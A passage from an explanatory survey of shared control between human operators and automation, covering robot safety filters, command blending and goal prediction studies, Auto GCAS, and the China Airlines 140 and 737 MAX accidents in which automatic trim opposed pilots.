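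Exempting a whole object can allow too much contact, though. In the button simulation, the robot's middle finger pressed against the guard around the target with a force of 8 to 9.35 N, because the filter no longer protected any part of the target. A stricter version allowed only the pad of the index finger to touch the button and restricted the direction of movement in each phase. It completed all nine runs without improper contact, compared with five of nine when the robot had no filter. But the designer has to specify the acceptable contacts in advance, so an operator who decides on the spot to nudge debris aside would still meet resistance.

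### What users make of safety filters

Safety filters can prevent many crashes. In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (Zhang, Tron and Khurshid, 2021), twelve people flew a simulated drone among 45 tree-like obstacles to photograph four targets. The drone crashed in 26 of 48 flights without assistance, and in 8 of 48 when the control stick pushed toward the nearest safe command with a force participants could overpower. It never crashed when a filter executed the nearest safe command, with or without the force. Average speed in the completed flights did not differ significantly.

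However, participants also disagreed more with the filter on, as measured by Zhang and colleagues from the difference between the participant's command and the safe one. Part of this increase is an artefact, because the comparison included only completed flights, and unassisted pilots crashed when their commands strayed too far from safety. The effect of adding force feedback to the filter is easier to interpret, because no flight failed in either condition. When participants could feel how the filter was changing their commands, they gave commands significantly closer to the safe ones. They were told nothing about the four conditions except that they might feel forces, so some of the disagreement with the filter alone may have occurred because they didn't know it was there.

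Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared the smallest safe change with a full takeover. They assigned 83 people to drive a simulated racing car with one of two filters or with none. Both filters used the same neural network, which estimated a safety score V for the car's current state x, and a score Q for taking a given action u in that state. The takeover filter followed the rule

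u = h if V(x) > 0, otherwise u = the safest available action

One filter left the driver in complete control until the last moment and then ignored the driver's input. The other chose the action closest to the driver's that satisfied Q(x, u) ≥ kV(x), where k, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the current score, V(x), that must remain after each step.

The minimal-change filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the takeover filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). Drivers with the minimal-change filter felt significantly more in control than drivers with the takeover filter, and not significantly less in control than unassisted drivers. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ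 significantly in safety. Both filter groups saw on-screen arrows showing the direction and size of every correction, so better information cannot explain why drivers with the minimal-change filter felt more in control than those with the takeover filter.

All participants, including those who received no AI assistance, were told that they might receive it. Drivers with the takeover filter rated the assistant as significantly less predictable than drivers with no assistant did. Lidard and colleagues warn that prolonged use of their minimal-change filter could make drivers over-reliant on it and limit their unassisted skill.

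Operators differ in whether they want assistance. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) had ten people move cubes through clutter with a simulated arm in virtual reality. Participants tried six setups, with and without a barrier filter and with and without automation that steered toward the cubes. One group preferred no assistance of any kind, and the other preferred steering assistance with the barrier filter. Ratings of workload and support did not differ significantly between setups, which is unsurprising with ten participants.

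Guler and colleagues' automated tests also show that a barrier function in software may fall short of the mathematical guarantee. On a path designed to clip the edges of a shelf, the arm averaged 16.8 collisions per run with the barrier filter and 44.1 without any obstacle avoidance. The remaining collisions occurred because the software moved the arm in discrete steps and approximated the constraint at each one.

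### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The strongest case for machine priority comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The Air Force first fielded it on F-16s, then on the F-35 in 2019. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

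Auto GCAS continually predicts the path that an automatic recovery would follow and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Waiting until then is the main protection against nuisance activations. Fighter pilots fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted to every close approach would disrupt their missions. A pilot who is aware of the ground normally starts to pull up sooner, so one who has not has probably lost track of the ground or lost consciousness. The designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions.

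Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system, so in Tessier and Dehais's terms the system has pre-emptability but no control guarantee. The pilot can use the override to stop a mistaken pull-up, and an unconscious pilot does not have to do anything to be rescued.

AFRL's record includes saves but not unwanted pull-ups, so it does not show how often the system interferes with pilots. It is also uncertain whether all 12 pilots would otherwise have died, although the system activates so late that they would have had little time to save themselves.

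The racing drivers disliked a last-moment takeover, but they experienced it far more often than pilots do with Auto GCAS. The filter overruled them for 19.7% of a ten-minute session, or about two minutes. Auto GCAS made its 11 saves over years of flying by a large fleet, and many pilots may never need it. Its safety rule is also easier to enforce, because terrain hardly changes and a map made in advance remains accurate. Pilots also have no legitimate reason to fly into a mountain, whereas a rover's operator may have good reason to drive through a curtain or push against a door.

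## Aircraft accidents in which pilots and automation worked against each other

Every arbitration rule described so far produces one command for one set of motors. Large aircraft, however, have two surfaces that raise and lower the nose. In the Airbus A300-600 and the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could use one surface to move the nose one way while the automation used the other to move it the opposite way. No rule reconciled the two commands, so the aircraft responded to their combined effect.

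The elevators are hinged panels on the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing on the tail whose whole angle can change. They move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Adjusting the stabiliser's angle, called trimming, lets the aircraft hold its attitude without anyone pushing on the column. If the stabiliser moves nose-up, a pilot can cancel the effect by moving the elevators nose-down, but this uses up part of their travel. On the A300-600, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabiliser movement has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator movement.

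### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300-600R was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 ft he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the thrust levers that starts a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). Thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed that the go lever had been triggered and told the first officer to disengage it, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to return to the descent path.

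Thirteen seconds after the slip, one pilot engaged both autopilots. Investigators could not determine which pilot did so, but thought the crew may have wanted help regaining the descent path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer was trying to land.

The table follows the reconstruction in the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). Times are in UTC, and a more negative stabiliser angle means more nose-up trim.

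| Time | Event | Stabiliser | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | −5.3° | 0 to 1° nose-down |
| 11:14:18 | Autopilots engage while he is pushing | −5.3° | 3.5° nose-down |
| 11:14:37 | Stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit | −12.3° | 8.5° nose-down |
| 11:14:49 | First officer disengages the autopilots | −12.3° | Still nose-down |
| 11:14:57 | Automatic stall protection adds thrust | −12.3° | 9.9° nose-down |
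| 11:15:03 | Captain takes over and pushes fully forward | −12.3° | Near nose-down limit |
| 11:15:45 | Aircraft hits the ground | | |

At first, the first officer's pushing and his reduction of thrust brought the nose down, and the aircraft began to descend at about 11:14:26. But his push kept the aircraft off the path the autopilots were commanding, so they kept trimming nose-up. By 11:14:30 the stabiliser's effect exceeded that of the elevators, and the nose began to rise although he was still pushing.

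Disengaging the autopilots did not undo their trimming, so the stabiliser stayed at its limit. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." Then the stall protection activated, which adds thrust when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Because the A300's engines hang below its wings, the extra thrust pushed the nose up. The captain took over, found that he could not stop the climb, and decided to go around, which meant adding thrust again. The nose rose to almost 53° and the aircraft stalled. It crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

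### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

In most modes, a force of more than 15 kg (about 147 N) on the column disconnected the A300's autopilot. Airbus had excluded go-around mode and the last part of landing mode. In those cases, a pilot who pushed hard on the column controlled the elevators for as long as the push lasted, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser.

The flight manual described this override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. It also warned pilots not to override an autopilot that was working normally, because the autopilot would trim against them. A pilot who feels the column resisting may not know which case applies, and the investigators thought the manual could confuse pilots.

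The crew's other attempts to regain control failed too. The cockpit recorder picked up three sounds that were probably the trim switch on the control wheel, but the switch did nothing while an autopilot was engaged. The crew also seem to have tried to select landing mode, which could not cancel go-around mode directly. They would have had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance. In *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that turning the trim wheel between the pilots by hand would have overridden the automatic trim. The pilots therefore had ways to take control of the stabiliser, but their most natural responses did not work.

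Airbus had known about the problem from incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which pilots pushed against the autopilot and ended up badly out of trim. In the last of these, near Moscow, an A310's autopilot disengaged while the crew were still pushing, with the stabiliser far nose-up. The nose rose to about 88°, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft went through four cycles of steep climb and descent before the crew recovered. For much of this time, they believed the autopilot was still on. A disconnect triggered by force on the controls therefore has to act early, because after a long struggle the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already far out of trim.

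In June 1993, Airbus issued a modification that let a 15 kg force disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 ft. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the aircraft's flight control computers next needed repair. None needed repair before the accident. The investigators concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim. This is plausible because the aircraft was well above 400 ft when the struggle began and the first officer was pushing against strong resistance.

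The French authorities made the modification compulsory in August 1994 and allowed 24 months for it. The FAA followed in November and allowed 60 days. However, a pilot who pushed against the autopilot during a go-around below 400 ft could still cause the same conflict, so the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission called for a disconnect and override design that would be safe at any altitude.

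The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also wanted an alert whenever the stabiliser moved, regardless of what moved it. Airbus had designed such a warning sound for both manual and automatic flight. After the British regulator asked for less of it during automatic landings, Airbus removed it from all automatic flight.

### The 737 MAX and its trim system

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic trim function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. MCAS trimmed the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too high. During each flight, it used a sensor on only one side of the aircraft.

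A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel. This also reset the system, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. Boeing's design assumed that the pilot would have trimmed the aircraft fully back to neutral before then. The rule resembles a timed override on a rover. If a faulty sensor keeps the reading too high, the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

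Pulling the column did not stop MCAS. Earlier 737s had a switch that cut off nose-down trim when a pilot pulled back. Because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down in that situation, Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active. As in the A300, a pilot could therefore hold the elevators one way while the automation moved the stabiliser the other.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

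After the flaps retracted for the second time, at 23:25:27 UTC, MCAS activated 21 times in about five minutes, on average every 16 seconds and for one to seven seconds each time. The captain trimmed nose-up after every activation. Recorded trim stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units on the aircraft's trim scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

The captain had to trim for longer than MCAS did because MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. One six-second activation lowered the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units, about 0.25 units a second. The captain needed eight seconds to bring it back to 6.27, about 0.2 units a second. A pilot who trimmed only as long as each activation lasted would therefore leave the trim a little lower each time.

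At 23:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds before confirming that he had control, but his later trim inputs were mostly too short.

| MCAS activates | Duration | Trim after MCAS | First officer trims nose-up | Force on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | 1 s | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 1 s, then 4 s | 29 kg |
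| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 2 s | 37 kg |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 2 s | 42 kg |

In these four rounds, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for ten. He also pulled the column with almost three times the force needed to disconnect an A300's autopilot in most modes. The recordings ended about ten seconds after the last activation in the table began, and everyone on board died.

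The captain handed the controls to the first officer but apparently did not pass on the method used to keep the aircraft in trim. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was okay.

### What the 737 MAX crews had been told

The flight manual and training for Lion Air's pilots did not mention MCAS. Boeing expected them to treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser and turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds, and its simulator tests never included repeated activations.

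The remedy had worked on the aircraft's previous flight, when the crew faced the same fault and stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. However, they did not report that they had used the switches or that the column had been shaking. The next crew spent much of their flight looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. MCAS also stopped whenever the captain trimmed, which may have made the fault look less like a runaway.

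The crew's performance also contributed. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators faulted the first officer for not following a procedure that could have stopped MCAS, and both pilots for poor coordination. The design was still at fault, because the crew had to diagnose a system they had never heard of amid several misleading alarms.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB agreed that the sensor data were wrong but attributed the error to an object, most likely a bird, knocking off the sensor's vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading,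 because Boeing had sent the information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash.

The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches and used them, but the stabiliser was already far nose-down, and at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand to bring it back. The switches stopped further automatic trim but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which they needed to undo what MCAS had already done. When they restored electric trim, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

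After the second crash, authorities grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, as Flightradar24 recounts. Boeing made three changes to MCAS. It now activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Its trim is also limited to an amount that pilots can always overcome with the column. The last change addresses the conflict between actuators most directly, because pilots can use the elevators to cancel the effect of MCAS even if they never work out what is wrong.

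### Which input prevailed

| | China Airlines 140 | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew could see | "GO AROUND" on a display, and trim indicators low in a dark cockpit | Conflicting speeds and altitudes, and no alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed |
| Effect of the pilot's trim switch | None while the autopilot was engaged | Stopped MCAS, which could act again five seconds later |
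| Effect of force on the column | Moved the elevators but did not stop the stabiliser | Same |
| What would have stopped the automatic trim | Autopilot disconnect button | Cutout switches |

At Nagoya, the first officer's input prevailed for about twelve seconds after the autopilots engaged, and then the stabiliser overpowered it. On Lion Air 610, control of the stabiliser alternated between MCAS and the captain, whose trim inputs countered MCAS until it activated again. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, each could pre-empt the other's control of the stabiliser. Using the cutout switches would have prevented MCAS from regaining control.

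In both accidents, opposing the automation with the column hid the problem for a while. The aircraft flew roughly as the pilot wanted as long as the elevators cancelled the stabiliser's effect, but this left less elevator travel in reserve. At Nagoya, pushing the column also caused the autopilot to trim further. On the 737, MCAS kept trimming because of a false reading, not because the pilot pulled the column. Trimming back was the right response there, provided the pilot trimmed far enough each time.

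The Nagoya crew had better information about what the automation was doing than the Lion Air pilots, who did not know that the system existed. The Nagoya captain correctly told the first officer twice that go-around mode was still on, but does not seem to have realised that this mode was moving the stabiliser. A mode display could have helped a pilot who understood the mode's effects, but the captain also needed to know where the stabiliser was and that pushing the control column would make it move further.

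### Conflicts between a robot's arm and its base

A remotely operated robot can have the same conflict if two sets of motors affect the same motion. Suppose a rover carries an arm, and the operator extends the gripper toward a valve at 0.1 m/s while the automation backs the base away at 0.1 m/s to keep clear of a wall. The gripper stays still, although both commands are carried out in full. If the arm has 0.5 m of reach left, it is fully extended after five seconds, and the gripper then moves away from the valve while the operator is still commanding it forward.

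To detect this conflict, the software would have to compare the effects of both commands on the gripper. A rule that arbitrates only between commands to the wheels would miss it, because only the automatic retreat is commanding the wheels. Cancelling the retreat at the last moment would not solve the problem, since the arm would still be at its limit, much as the stabiliser was when the Nagoya crew disengaged the autopilots. A safer design would limit how far the base can retreat while the operator is using the arm, or warn the operator well before the arm runs out of reach.

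The accidents are a poorer guide to what a remote operator would notice. The first officer at Nagoya could feel the column resisting him and the aircraft pitching up, whereas someone using an ordinary joystick feels only its spring and may be watching delayed video. The captain was closer to a remote operator's position before he took over, because he could see the displays and the runway but could not feel the force on the column. The first officer did not tell him how strong it was. When the captain took the controls, he felt the resistance immediately but still did not work out where it came from, so physical feedback can reveal a conflict without revealing its cause.

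Most ground robots can stop while the operator works out what is wrong, whereas these pilots had to keep flying. If the gripper is not moving as expected, the operator can halt the arm and the base and check their positions. A drone in strong wind or an underwater vehicle in a current may, like an aircraft, be unable to stop.

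## Blending the two commands into a weighted mix

The A300's tail combined the pilot's command with the autopilot's, although nobody had chosen how much each should count. Blending combines the two commands deliberately, in software, before they reach the motors:

executed command = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × automation's command

As before, α is the machine share. The commands may be velocities or positions, and for a robot arm they usually have several components, such as three for movement and three for rotation. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, reports that wheelchair researchers use this formula widely and that it has become a de facto standard elsewhere in shared control.

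### Setting the machine share

The simplest blend keeps α fixed, for instance at 0.5. The automation then has as much influence when it has misjudged the operator's goal as when it has judged it correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should follow the robot's confidence in its prediction of the goal. One of their measures of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D = 1 m, confidence is 0.2 when the gripper is 0.8 m from a cup and 0.9 when it is 0.1 m away. A second function turns confidence into a machine share. Timid assistance raises α gradually and never reaches 1, while aggressive assistance takes full control soon after confidence passes a threshold.

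Some blends set α without predicting the operator's goal. They raise it when the two commands point in similar directions, or lower it when a learned policy is in a situation unlike its training data. These signals can conflict. If a policy reaches for the wrong cup in a familiar kitchen, its low uncertainty favours a high α, but its disagreement with the operator favours a low one.

### When full stick is not enough

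At α = 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel. If the operator commands 0.5 m/s forward and the automation 0.5 m/s in reverse, the rover stands still, and an operator who sees only the video cannot tell this from a failed motor.

Whether pushing harder helps depends on how far the stick goes. Let H be the speed that full stick commands and m the speed at which the automation opposes it. The rover moves the operator's way only if

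(1 − α)H > αm, which means α < H/(H + m)

For a full stick of 1.0 m/s against 0.5 m/s in reverse, α must be below 1.0/1.5, or two thirds.

| Machine share α | Rover at full stick | Stick command needed to advance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 m/s forward | 0.83 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.25 m/s forward | 1.5 m/s |
| 2/3 | Stationary | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.8 | 0.2 m/s in reverse | 4.5 m/s |

Only the first command in the last column is within the stick's range. If the automation's share grows with its confidence, that growth can also take the operator past the limit during a manoeuvre. Suppose α equals the distance-based confidence above, and the automation is driving the rover toward the wrong doorway at 0.5 m/s. With full stick, the operator can turn the rover back only until it is a third of a metre from the doorway.

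Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, apart from some contrived exceptions, a blend cannot trap the robot in one place whatever the operator does. In the main exception, the automation responds to every possible input with a directly opposing command and sets α to the value that cancels it. The theorem does not guarantee that the operator can move the robot in the direction they want. At α = 2/3, full stick holds the rover still and any weaker push lets it roll backwards, which counts as escaping even though the operator cannot go forward.

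### Passing an obstacle on opposite sides

Suppose there is a post straight ahead of the rover. The operator steers 30° to the left of it and the automation steers 30° to the right, at the same speed. Either command alone would be safe, but in an equal blend the sideways parts cancel and the forward parts remain, so the rover drives straight at the post at 87% of that speed.

Trautman argues that adjusting the weights does not solve this problem. Nearly equal weights steer the robot into the obstacle, a high weight on the machine's command overrides an operator whose route was safe, and a low one leaves the operator without assistance.

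He also proves a more general result. His model describes the operator's future path and the robot's future path as probability distributions, and it defines the best shared path as part of the most probable combination of operator, robot and surrounding people, given the data so far. Combinations in which the robot's path f stays close to the operator's path h score higher, by a factor such as exp(−(h − f)²/2γ), where a smaller γ ties the two more tightly. If the model takes the operator's input literally and the automation's distribution is a single bell curve with variance σ², the best path is exactly a linear blend, with

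α = γ/(γ + σ²)

The automation gets more weight when its plan leaves little room for deviation, or when the designer cares less about staying close to the operator's command.

If either distribution has more than one peak, linear blending is in general no longer optimal. For example, a post with a safe route on each side produces two peaks. The blend averages the highest peak from each distribution, even if a lower peak would have suited both the operator and the autonomous system.

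In an invented example, a rover has to pass a post. The automation gives a weight of 0.6 to passing 1 m to the right of the post's centre and 0.4 to passing 1 m to the left, while the operator is heading for a point 0.8 m to the left. An equal blend of the operator's path and the automation's higher-weighted route passes 0.1 m to the right of centre and hits the post. Trautman's method multiplies each route's weight by a factor that shrinks with the route's distance from the operator's path. If the variances in that factor add up to 0.5 m², the right-hand route scores 0.6 × e^(−3.24), or 0.02, and the left-hand route scores 0.4 × e^(−0.04), or 0.38, so the rover passes on the left.

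The proof holds for any measure of agreement between operator and robot, but "optimal" means most probable under the model, so a poor model of the operator can still produce a poor path. Trautman also concedes that a blend is optimal when the two favourites are close together. He ran no experiments for the paper, and the proof does not show how often blending causes collisions. An operator who sees the post approaching would normally steer further away from it.

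A designer could add a guard that ignores unsafe operator commands. Trautman (2017), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, objects that such a guard also blocks commands based on good judgement. In one of his thought experiments, a driver wants to merge into heavy traffic and has made eye contact with another driver who will leave a gap. The automation finds no route safe enough, so the guard keeps the car in place. A filter that makes the smallest safe change to the operator's command would interfere less, but it would also stop the car short of a gap that its data did not show as safe.

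### Predicting the operator's goal

A blend that steers toward a goal depends on correctly predicting which goal the operator intends. The easiest method is to pick the object nearest the gripper, but this ignores the path the operator has taken so far. Dragan and Srinivasa instead compare that path with the most direct path to each object and favour the object for which the operator has made the smallest detour.

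Suppose the gripper started 1.0 m from a cup and 1.5 m from a bottle. The operator has moved it 0.6 m, and it is now 0.70 m from the cup and 0.95 m from the bottle. The cup is still nearer, but reaching it by this route would take 1.30 m in total, a detour of 0.30 m compared with the direct path. The detour for the bottle is only 0.05 m. If an object's probability falls by a factor of e for every 10 cm of detour, the bottle has a probability of 92%.

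This calculation compares only the objects the robot knows about. If the operator is heading for a third, unlisted object, the detours might be 0.8 m for the bottle and 1.2 m for the cup. Neither object explains the operator's path well, but the bottle still gets a probability of 98% because its detour is 0.4 m shorter.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), Zurek, Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated arm. When they steered efficiently toward a goal that the robot did not know, the probability of one known goal quickly approached 1, and a blend based on that probability would have left the user with no control. A blend based on distance also failed because the route passed near a known goal, so the robot pulled toward that goal and the user had to work against it.

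Their remedy is to measure, in absolute terms, how well the best-fitting known goal explains the user's input. This measure, β, is high when the user's path is close to the most efficient one for that goal. The automation's share of the command is 1 − 1/β when β is above 1, and zero otherwise, so a β of 4 gives it a share of 0.75. If β is low for every known goal, the user has full control, and the robot can ask for demonstrations and add the new task to its list.

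### Timid and aggressive assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa tested assistance with both right and wrong predictions of the user's target. Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their arms in front of a tracking camera, and tried to grasp one of two objects on a table. The target was always the farther object. In half the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the correct target. In the other half, the robot assumed the user wanted the nearer object until the user's input came closer to the target. Some targets were easy to reach and others lay at the limit of the interface. Each student did every type of task with both timid and aggressive assistance.

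A wrong prediction added 30.1 s on average, more than the 22.9 s that a hard target added. Timid assistance was significantly faster when the robot was wrong. When the robot was right, every user was faster with aggressive assistance on hard targets, but on easy targets the two types took about the same time and users were split on which they preferred. Some chose timid assistance in that case because they felt more in control.

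Overall, aggressive assistance was 19.4 s slower, but only because the robot was wrong in half the tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance would be more efficient overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. This figure is specific to their set-up, which had eight users and two kinds of target, but it suggests that designers should measure how accurately the robot predicts before giving its command a high weight.

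When aggressive assistance headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them. At Nagoya, by contrast, the first officer's push made the autopilot trim further against him.

Some users did not notice that the robot had taken over. They followed its motion and believed they were controlling it, because it was doing what they intended. This is evidence against Trautman's suggestion that disagreement must come before mode confusion. He reasons that a pilot who agrees with what the autopilot is doing is not confused, but these users agreed with the robot's motion and were still mistaken about whose command was producing it. The mistake was harmless while the robot's prediction was right, but they would have been poorly prepared if it changed.

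Users also moved less precisely when the assistance was aggressive, which made their goals harder to predict from their input.

### Assisting before the goal is clear

A robot can often help before it knows the goal. If someone wants to spear one of three bites of food on a plate, the fork has to point downward whichever bite they choose. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, designed assistance that uses the whole belief about the user's goal. It chooses the action a that minimises

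Σ p(g) × Q(g, x, u, a), summed over all possible goals g

where p(g) is the probability of the goal, x is the current state, u is the user's input and Q is the expected cost of taking action a now and then assisting as well as possible toward g. The robot executes the sum of u and a, so it adds to the user's command without scaling it down. An action that helps with every goal has a low total cost even if all the goals are equally likely. If the gripper is midway between two goals on opposite sides, no action helps with both, and the robot waits for more input.

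An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the method assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants, which is reasonable while the user keeps steering. Javdani and colleagues tested a version that scored actions only by distance to the goals and ignored obstacles, so they did not test whether the method solves the problem of passing an obstacle on the left or right.

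In their first experiment, ten people with robotics experience grasped a canteen, a block and a cup. The belief-based method was significantly faster than a blend with distance-based confidence and needed less joystick input. Yet participants felt significantly more in control with the blend. They also tended to prefer it, though not to a statistically significant degree, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the blend) to 7 (the belief-based method), where 4 meant no preference. One participant recognised that the belief-based method was faster but disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own". Participants who preferred the blend had often steered against the belief-based assistance, while some who preferred the assistance had learned to let it carry out most of the task.

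The second experiment used a harder task. Participants used a two-axis joystick to position a fork with six directions of motion, so they had to switch between three modes. Of the 23 people recruited, 22 provided usable data. The belief-based method was significantly faster than both direct control and blending, and led to more successful attempts. This time participants also ranked it above blending.

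The blend performed poorly because its help came late. Its confidence first reached the required threshold after 29.4 s on average, and by then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to face downward. The blend assisted for only 31% of the time and was not significantly better than direct control in success, time or number of mode switches. The delay is a weakness of the distance-based confidence measure, and a blend with a better predictor might have helped sooner.

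The belief-based method could also make users fight the automation. If the camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. The experimenters never explained the methods, so users did not always know what caused a problem. Nineteen users failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the system, which "seemed off for some reason", although it was only carrying out their commands.

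*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* keeps the whole belief but returns to a weighted mix. The controller infers the goal from the operator's stick movements and gaze, and sets the machine share to 1 − E. Here E is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The controller then plans a short path that balances the position the operator has commanded against the positions of the goals. Apart from its limits on speed, orientation and distance to obstacles, its formula draws the arm toward

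E × operator's position + (1 − E) × average position of the goals, weighted by probability

This can average two goals, just as ordinary blending averages two commands. If two of six objects each have a probability of 50%, E is 0.39 and the machine share is 0.61, even though the controller cannot determine which of the two the operator wants. The automation then pulls toward the empty space between them until the operator's glance or stick movement makes one object more likely.

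Twenty participants used the controller to pick three items from a container. Compared with two predictive controllers that rely on distance, it cut retrieval time by at least 61% and operator input by at least 60%. It differed from them in both its use of gaze data and its arbitration, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to these reductions.

### Working against misdirected assistance

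Many goal-prediction methods assume that people steer as they would without assistance. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption in two experiments. In the first, 24 people moved a ball around a screen to pop bubbles, with a machine share of 0, 0.5 or 1. They popped more bubbles as the share rose, and changed how they steered. At 0.5, many aimed roughly at a cluster of bubbles and left the fine movements to the software. At 1, their key presses affected only the software's estimate of which bubble they wanted. Ten participants described pressing keys more or less at random, and some worked out that they were no longer in control.

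In the second experiment, 30 passers-by on a university campus used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance was deliberately wrong, pulling the arm toward three false goals arranged in a triangle around the cups. Each person made four attempts with a machine share of 0.5, then four more at a difficulty that depended on how well they had done.

| Attempts | Machine share | Arm speed | Participants | Successful attempts |
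|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.5 | Normal | All 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Last four, easier | 0.2 | Half | 16 with 0 or 1 success | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Last four, unchanged | 0.5 | Normal | 9 with 2 successes | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Last four, harder | 0.8 | 1.5 times normal | 5 with 3 or 4 successes | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Every participant succeeded at least once. The success rates do not isolate the effect of the machine's share of the command, because the speed changed with that share and the best participants got the hardest setting. Aronson and Short also did not test participants without assistance, so it is unknown how much the misdirected assistance worsened performance.

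The assistance command was as large as a full-stick command, so at a machine share of 0.5 full stick could only cancel a pull in the opposite direction, and at 0.8 it could not even do that. Participants therefore could not have succeeded just by resisting the pull, but they could also change it, because its direction depended on the arm's position and on the goal that the software inferred from the stick. Several described finding a position above a cup where the arm stayed more or less still, presumably because the pulls toward the false goals balanced there, and then starting the descent.

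Some participants first moved the stick just to see how the arm responded, and a goal predictor may mistake such movements for an attempt to reach something. The average number of successes rose slightly with practice, by 0.3 between the earlier and later attempts. The task was simple and participants could safely experiment, so the results may not apply to someone operating a moving vehicle with no time to learn how the assistance behaves.

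### Three rules with a pretrained policy

The autonomous command in a blend can now come from a general-purpose robot policy. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction into motions. Such policies can fail when objects are in unfamiliar places or the task changes, so a person may need to correct them.

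Zhou and colleagues compared three rules. In all of them, the policy has full control (α = 1) when the user gives no input. They differ in what happens when the user moves the stick:

- Takeover sets α to 0, which is operator priority with a momentary override.
- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- Agreement-based blending sets α to 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the user's command and the policy's.

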